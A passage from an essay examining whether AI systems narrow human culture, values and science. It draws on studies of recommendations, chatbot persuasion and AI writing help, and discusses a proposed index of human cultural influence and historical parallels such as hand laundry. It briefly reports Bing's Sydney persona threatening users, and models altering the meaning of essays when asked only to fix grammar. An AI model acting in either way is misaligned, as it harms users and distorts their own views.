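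Taste in music may be easier to narrow. In 2020 Ashton Anderson and colleagues reported that Spotify users who relied more on recommendations listened to less varied music. Users whose listening became more varied over time did so mainly by choosing more of the music themselves. People with narrow tastes may be happier with recommendations, so the study doesn't establish whether recommendations narrow what people listen to.

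Chatbots now also choose what readers see when they summarise a text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that when models pick the most important sentences in a text, they agree with each other several times more than with human readers. Someone who compares two AI summaries may therefore feel reassured that they match, even though both left out the same sentence. In the country of ten million, such omissions could do more harm than dull songs, because the 10,000 people with an unusual way of life depend on others noticing them.

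### Talking it over with a machine

The third route is the most direct, because people often work out what they value by arguing with someone. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed several hundred Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted people's judgements towards its own position, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and about 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it. The researchers measured one judgement straight after the advice, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

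Other experiments did check whether the effects lasted. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was no stronger two months later. In a much larger British experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues told models to argue for political positions. The conversations shifted opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, and about two-fifths of the shift remained after a month.

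These models were meant to persuade, but ordinary writing help might have an unintended effect. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI model. Among people who had it write much of the essay, nearly 70 per cent more essays took no side. But participants decided how much to use it, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it write anything. People without a firm opinion may have been more likely to have it write much of their essay.

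A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The models changed the meaning even when told only to correct grammar, and they all moved the essays in a similar direction. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The test measured only how the models changed the essays, and a student who read the new ending might have crossed it out.

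Persuasion doesn't necessarily make people more alike, since friends, priests and newspapers have always persuaded people in different directions. The worry is that the few AI models now talking to hundreds of millions of people share the same leanings. Losing some variety will sometimes be an improvement, as it was when the people who gave up a conspiracy theory ended up with less varied but better beliefs. Still, a good AI partner could help people test values while reducing the number of values they have to test.

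### Is science narrowing?

Science is better documented than most of culture. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for ones that used AI (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But a sample of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of subject matter than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with each other. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data.

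Most of these papers used older methods such as image-recognition networks, and AI papers were under 1 per cent of the total. AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects, but science as a whole narrows only if scientists leave other subjects to write them. They may well do so when the rewards are this large.

More recent counts show little sign of a loss of variety so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling since 2015, long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike after 2022, but most of the increase came from standard passages, such as those on licences and authors' roles.

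*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that research became somewhat more varied. Among 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists, 35.5 per cent published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022, and papers were spread more evenly over topics. Scientists whose prose shows signs of AI were already exploring new fields more than others before 2023, so AI may have contributed little to the change.

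These counts come from a period when people still chose nearly all the research questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents propose 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from. If agents come to choose the topics, the reassuring figures for 2025 may be a poor guide to later years.

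### What machines might add

AI can also produce ideas that people had not. Brinkmann and colleagues argue in their 2023 essay *Machine culture* that machines now contribute new game strategies, as the Go programs did, along with new images and scientific results. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* goes further and treats AI as a new and partly alien participant in social life, whose effects nobody can infer from how well it imitates people. It also cites experiments in which large groups of people, without any AI, invented categories and arrived at surprisingly similar ones. Human culture therefore has its own tendencies to converge, and AI with different tendencies might disrupt them.

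The clearest measured case is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 it gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation for narrowing, that researchers go where the data are, because AlphaFold supplied structural data for proteins that had none.

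New values are harder for AI to find than new protein structures because they can't be checked quickly. A laboratory can test a predicted structure, and the rules of Go determine who has won. If an AI proposed a new idea of friendship, people would have to live by it for years before anyone could say whether it was good. Some of the new things AI produces are also unwelcome. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot brought out a persona that nobody had designed, called Sydney, which declared its love for people and threatened them. *Memetic Capture* cites reports that other companies' models could soon imitate Sydney, probably because their training data included so many articles about it.

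### An index of human influence

*Memetic Capture* proposes that governments track all this with a Cultural Human Influence Index. For each country and date, it adds up four scores between 0 and 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights (w) add up to 1, and assemblies of citizens would set them.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI's share of attention, averaged over areas such as music and news |
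| Selection | Share of decisions about what to distribute that people meaningfully oversee, with more weight for channels that reach more people |
| Participation | Time people spend with other people, divided by that time plus time spent with AI |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture divided by variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1 |

Counting attention rather than output is sensible. If streams stand for attention, Deezer would score 0.97 to 0.99 for production, even on days when machines supply most of the new tracks. It would score lower for selection, unless staff regularly overruled the software that automatically finds AI tracks and removes them from recommendations. Deezer would then lose marks for filtering that protects human musicians.

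Combining the scores can hide a low one. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.7 overall, the same as one that scores 0.7 on everything, although people in the first have lost nearly all say over what reaches them. Sahoo guards against this by monitoring each score separately. A fast fall in any score would oblige regulators to investigate, and a slower fall would trigger a review of the citizens' assemblies' own rules once the score crossed a warning threshold.

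Time is also a rough measure of influence. The index gives more weight to an hour of dictating emails to a chatbot than to five minutes of asking it whether to leave a marriage, though the five minutes may influence the person more. It also counts an evening as human company when two friends spend it repeating opinions that each got from the same model.

The diversity score has the most serious fault, because it can rise when human culture becomes less varied. Suppose human culture scores 3 for variety and AI-made culture scores 1.5, which gives a diversity score of 0.5. If people then copy the machines until their own variety also falls to 1.5, the diversity score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may shrink and suggests that the citizens' assemblies adjust for it, but the assemblies' members would have grown up in the narrower culture.

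If human censors had to approve every song and broadcast, and people talked only to each other, a country without AI would get full marks on the other three scores (production, selection and participation) even if nobody dared to try anything new. A better index would track the variety of what people make and do over time, regardless of who or what influenced them, and count how often a second person took up something unusual.

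## Could other sources of values make up for the loss?

Gallup found in 1936 that 18 per cent of Americans approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her, while 72 per cent disapproved. By 1969, 55 per cent approved, and YouGov reports that 88 per cent do now. Anyone who thinks machines will erode people's values needs a way to tell erosion from a change like this one, which most people now consider progress.

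People could judge a change in values by at least three standards:

1. People today would approve of the new values.
2. The new values came from a process that people could accept, because it was free, informed and open to challenge.
3. Later generations keep the means to revise their values.

The end of hand laundry is a useful case for comparing sources of values, because a very old household routine disappeared while opinions about women's work were changing.

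### From the washboard to the machine

About 98 per cent of American households washed clothes on a scrub board in 1900, according to *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024). The paper cites a study of farm wives in 1945–46, which estimated that a 38-pound load took about four hours to wash by hand and 41 minutes with electric machines. Ironing it took four and a half hours with old irons and an hour and three-quarters with an electric one.

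Laundry passed on values and beliefs, though few people would call it a slow practice. In Brittany, women rinsed clothes at communal wash-houses, which Centre Morbihan Tourisme describes as rare places where only women gathered and could talk. They also handed down superstitions, such as the belief, reported by The Connexion, that anyone who did laundry on Good Friday risked washing her own burial shroud.

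Historians disagree about how much the machines changed women's lives. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that an average American household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 hours in 1975, and they think this helped women take paid jobs. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) summarises research by the economist Valerie Ramey, who also counted childcare, shopping and household management. She found that full-time housewives worked only about six hours a week less in 1965 than in 1900, and that changes in their education and in the number and ages of their children could explain the whole drop. In *More Work for Mother*, Cowan (1985) argues that the machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, while standards of cleanliness rose. Washing machines therefore explain only part of the change in opinion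 about working wives.

### Three verdicts on one change

By the first standard, present approval, the change was a corruption, since most Americans in 1936 disapproved of the values their grandchildren would hold. Some of them may have been thinking mainly of the shortage of jobs in the Depression. But even in 1993, 43 per cent told Gallup that it was generally better for society if the man achieved outside the home and the woman looked after the home. Present approval measures how far values have moved, regardless of direction, so it would condemn most moral progress. It is still useful as a warning before an irreversible step.

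The new values only partly meet the second standard. Families chose to buy the machines, but advertisers had promised them leisure. One Irish advertisement of the 1930s described a housewife "free to rest and read", but if Cowan is right, many buyers mostly got cleaner clothes rather than more free time. The old values do worse. Girls learned that laundry was women's work before they were old enough to object, and many American school boards refused to employ married women. Critics who expect new values to come from a fair process should hold the old ones to the same standard.

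The process is harder to judge when an AI system shapes what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that purchases and time spent on a product are then poor evidence that it benefits people. The stronger the system's influence, the more important it is that people endorse their new preferences on reflection and can challenge or reverse the change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction for at least 14 days. The paper suggests that such persuasion may last longer than ordinary human influence, which is doubtful because David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

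Influence alone doesn't make a process unfair. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as a distortion when an AI system helps someone express a value they already held or corrects a factual mistake behind their view. By this test, a man's view isn't distorted if he opposed working wives because he thought their children suffered, then changed his mind when he saw evidence that they didn't. But even a fair process can produce bad values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that democratic procedures don't guarantee good results, since majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms.

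By the third standard, the end of hand laundry did little harm. Women who earned wages could more easily leave a bad marriage or pay for a campaign, so more people had the means to challenge the values they grew up with. They lost the wash-house but had other places to talk, and anyone who preferred to wash by hand still could. Yao distinguishes a task that has become unnecessary, such as grinding grain, from an exercise that also developed people's judgement. Hand laundry seems to have been mostly the first kind.

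In *Efficiency Isn't the Point*, Leonard (2026) is more reluctant to give up such chores and suggests that perhaps people should wash dishes by hand. She argues that people who save time on a task miss things they would have come across by chance. Her argument is persuasive for her example of a researcher who finds new projects while looking up footnotes, but less so for someone who has to handle 38 pounds of wet laundry.

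Another household craft, cotton weaving, did more for women. Between 1300 and 1840, women in parts of China earned substantial incomes by weaving cotton at home. *High-Value Work and the Rise of Women* (Xue 2014) finds that people in those regions today are less likely to believe that men are inherently more capable than women. It finds no comparable effect in regions where women did only less valuable work, such as growing cotton. Women could therefore have lost a source of respect when home weaving disappeared. But the respect seems to have come largely from the income, so another well-paid occupation might have given them as much.

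The third standard fits the thesis about slow practices best, because it doesn't assume that today's values are right. It is also permissive, since a cruel society would pass if its members could change their minds. And people may lose the capacities they need to revise their values without noticing the loss. Yao argues that these capacities depend on regular use, and that the harm from losing them usually appears only when someone needs to challenge or repair a system.

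### A loss that nobody feels

*Memetic Capture* calls a related difficulty the "reflexivity problem". People judge their culture by values they learned from it. If AI gradually changes those values, people may never feel a loss, just as someone who has never cared about the inside of a drawer doesn't miss good joinery. Boycotts, elections and public consultations depend on people noticing a loss, so Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to review new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them.

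This argument, like Kulveit's expectation that disempowerment will feel fine, can make the thesis impossible to refute, because people's contentment would support the thesis as much as their complaints do. Defenders of the thesis have to say in advance what result would count against it.

The history of women's work is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that people can never see past the values their culture gave them. Most Americans in 1936 had grown up with the belief that a wife shouldn't earn money if her husband could support her. If the strongest version were true, that belief should have lasted. But people learn many values at once, and these can conflict. For example, a girl who learned that hard work deserves a reward could eventually ask why her own work didn't earn one.

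A weaker version, that such losses are hard to notice, is more plausible and easier to test. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who knew both. Many women who had washed clothes by hand for years switched to machines, and hardly any went back, although nothing prevented them. If people who had served long apprenticeships moved to AI-assisted work and were equally unwilling to return, that would count against the thesis, provided they had not forgotten what the old work was like.

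In another test, researchers could record why today's joiners and scientists value what they do, and show those reasons to young people in thirty years. Young people who could explain the reasons fairly and still reject them would have changed their minds. If they could not understand the reasons at all, the case for a hidden loss would be stronger.

Sahoo accepts that a community may knowingly choose a culture made largely by AI. He would respect that choice but keep the means to reverse it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), he describes the danger of locking in today's values. Yet the assemblies he proposes could themselves lock in those values by blocking new forms of culture before anyone had tried them. He wants assemblies to renew their decisions regularly, but members would have little experience of what their predecessors had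 blocked.

### Where else values come from

Families and stories are good at passing on values. Descendants of plough farmers kept their ancestors' beliefs about women for generations. In a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Melanie Xue says her folklore research found that traditional stories are an important source of values today. Of the three functions of slow practices, passing on values is probably the easiest to replace.

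People can also test values through religion and argument. John Woolman was a young Quaker in New Jersey when his employer told him, in 1742, to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but said he thought slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. He later earned his living as a tailor and spent much of his life visiting Quaker slaveholders and trying to persuade them that slavery was wrong. In 1776 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia decided to expel members who refused to free the people they held. Woolman could not have learned from tailoring that slavery was wrong. He got that principle from his religion, and other Quakers came to accept it through long argument.

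This is good evidence that a society can correct a terrible mistake without help from its crafts. But the correction was slow. Quakers in Pennsylvania had first protested against slavery in 1688, and Woolman's method depended on meeting people face to face. MacIntyre counts sustaining a household or a political community as a practice too, so on his definition some of the alternatives to slow practices are slow practices themselves.

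Friendship has an advantage over most work as a source of values, because friends are hard to replace. Someone who is ill may want a visit from a particular friend, even if a machine would be better company. People who depend on each other in this way learn what they owe each other, and they aren't making a product that a machine could make more cheaply.

New practices can also develop around machines. In the nineteenth century, photography took much of the portrait painters' business and then became a practice with its own standards. People who direct teams of AI agents may develop a similar practice. But a practice needs standards that last long enough for someone to master and teach them. Photographers could use most of the same skills for decades, while AI models change every few months.

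Other sources of values can make up for the loss of slow practices only if AI doesn't weaken those sources too. People already ask chatbots for moral advice and companionship. If they also come to rely on AI for sermons, political arguments and bedtime stories, it could weaken these other sources at the same time as the slow practices.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Optimists think that freedom from paid work could help slow practices, because many people who would like to learn an instrument or build a boat are too tired after work. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People might then work fifteen hours a week and learn what he called "the art of life itself". But he also feared the change, and gave the example of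 well-off wives who had lost their traditional tasks, no longer found it amusing to cook, clean and mend, and could find nothing better to do.

Keynes predicted wealth more accurately than leisure. American workers' productivity rose eightfold during the twentieth century, according to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, but leisure per person rose by only about four or five hours a week. People used most of the gains to buy more goods, spent longer in school, and often replaced one kind of work with another.

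When people get extra time, they mostly seem to rest. In 2013 Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis reported that Americans who worked less during the 2008 recession spent about half the lost hours on leisure, mainly sleep and television, and about 30 per cent on housework and similar tasks. Many of these people were short of money and looking for jobs, so they may be a poor guide to a rich society where nobody has to work.

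AI already seems to be freeing some time at home. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, they predicted adoption from the websites each household had used in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that adopting it made leisure browsing more than four times as long, while time on productive tasks such as study and job searches stayed the same. An effect this large calls for some caution, because the method assumes that the households' earlier browsing affected their later leisure only through ChatGPT. The data give no sign of a turn to slow practices, but they leave out phones and everything people do offline, such as woodwork.

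### After a lottery win

In surveys, between 65 and 93 per cent of workers say they would keep working if they won a large sum of money. In *Economically Forced to Work*, Paulsen argues that this question exaggerates people's commitment to work, because respondents can say only whether they would continue or stop. Someone might want a different job, or to work only two days a week.

Real winners behave in more varied ways. In *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, Furaker and Hedenus (2009) found that under 12 per cent of the Swedish winners they studied quit work. About 24 per cent took unpaid full-time leave, 16 per cent reduced their hours and 62 per cent did none of these. Larger prizes made leave and shorter hours considerably more common.

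Two larger studies measured earnings. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, followed 90,731 Americans of working age who won at least $30,000. Their earnings fell by about 11 per cent. For every extra dollar a year from its winnings, a household earned about 50 cents less from work. In Sweden, Cesarini, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimated a reduction in earnings of only about 11 cents per dollar over a lifetime.

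Most of the American prizes were too small to free anyone from work. After tax, the median prize was about $44,000 per adult, or $1,900 a year if the winner spread it over the rest of their life. The results are therefore better evidence about a modest basic income than about the abundance Keynes imagined.

Lottery winners don't appear to suffer from having less need to work. Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* describes a survey sent to almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players, in which people who had won more were more satisfied with their lives many years later, though not clearly happier. But being satisfied isn't the same as having a working source of values, and the survey doesn't show whether winners used their time to learn a craft. Winners can also usually return to work, and they live among people who still have jobs, neither of which would be true if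 machines did nearly all the work.

### Building a house for fun

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which people never had to do anything, and he thought that games might be all that was left to do. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to use a club. In Suits's utopia, anyone could have a house at once, so a man who wanted to build one anyway would be playing a game in the same sense.

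In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom points out that very advanced technology could make much of our leisure unnecessary as well as our jobs. If a pill kept people fit, for example, they would lose one of their reasons to exercise. He thinks people could still set themselves artificial purposes and enjoy activities for their own sake. Some purposes would also remain because others wanted a particular person to do something, as when a family wants its own members to keep up a tradition.

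C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to think that games could form values. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that players take on a goal for a while, care about it intensely and then put it aside. Someone who plays many games therefore tries out many ways of deciding and acting, which is a low-stakes version of Mill's experiments in living. Nguyen also warns that people who get used to the unusually clear success that games offer may want the rest of life to be as simple.

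Defenders of work can reply that games lack the necessity, stakes and dependence on others that seem to have changed people such as the sea fishermen of Bahia. This is too sweeping, because some pastimes have high stakes and make people depend on each other. Two climbers choose to go up a mountain, but once they share a rope, either can kill the other by being careless. They might well learn as much about trust as a fishing crew does.

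Games lack a need that comes from outside the activity. If climbers stayed at home, nobody else would be worse off. A game can teach people to meet a standard, but it rarely shows them that they have misunderstood what somebody else needs. Carina Coyne changed her mind about her fleeces because she wanted a warm blanket and had made a cold one. Suits raises another problem through his Grasshopper, who fears that many people would not think life worth living if they believed they were only playing.

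Voluntary work can combine free choice with real need. Most lifeboat crews in Britain and Ireland are volunteers, and people may drown if a crew does its job badly. Yet if rescue drones saved more lives, it would be wrong to keep sending slower boats for the sake of the crews' characters. This kind of need is hard to preserve on purpose, because someone has to keep depending on people for help that a machine could give.

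### Is anyone entitled to keep a source of values?

Some people would say that this settles the matter, because values ought to change as people learn more, and a craft need not be kept up just because it once taught honesty or patience. On this view, people can't insist that their grandchildren acquire values the way they did, any more than Breton women in 1900 could have required later women to meet at the wash-house. If young people can live well and think critically without joinery, they do nothing wrong by giving it up.

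The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for more caution in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), saying that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when something slightly better could replace it. Someone who loves an old friend doesn't trade them for a slightly kinder one. This argument gives a society a reason to pay for workshops and laboratories that machines could outperform. It doesn't justify making people work in them, and it is weak when the replacement is much better, as washing machines were for laundry.

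Future people have a better claim than the practices themselves. They didn't choose the culture they will grow up in, and they will need some way to find out what is wrong with it. People today could meet that claim without saving any particular craft, but they would have to check, before the last teachers retire, that the replacement does the same job. A country that supports a few unnecessary workshops wastes some money, but one that lets workshops close and later needs them may have to wait, as the Polar Inuit did, for someone who still remembers how to do the work.
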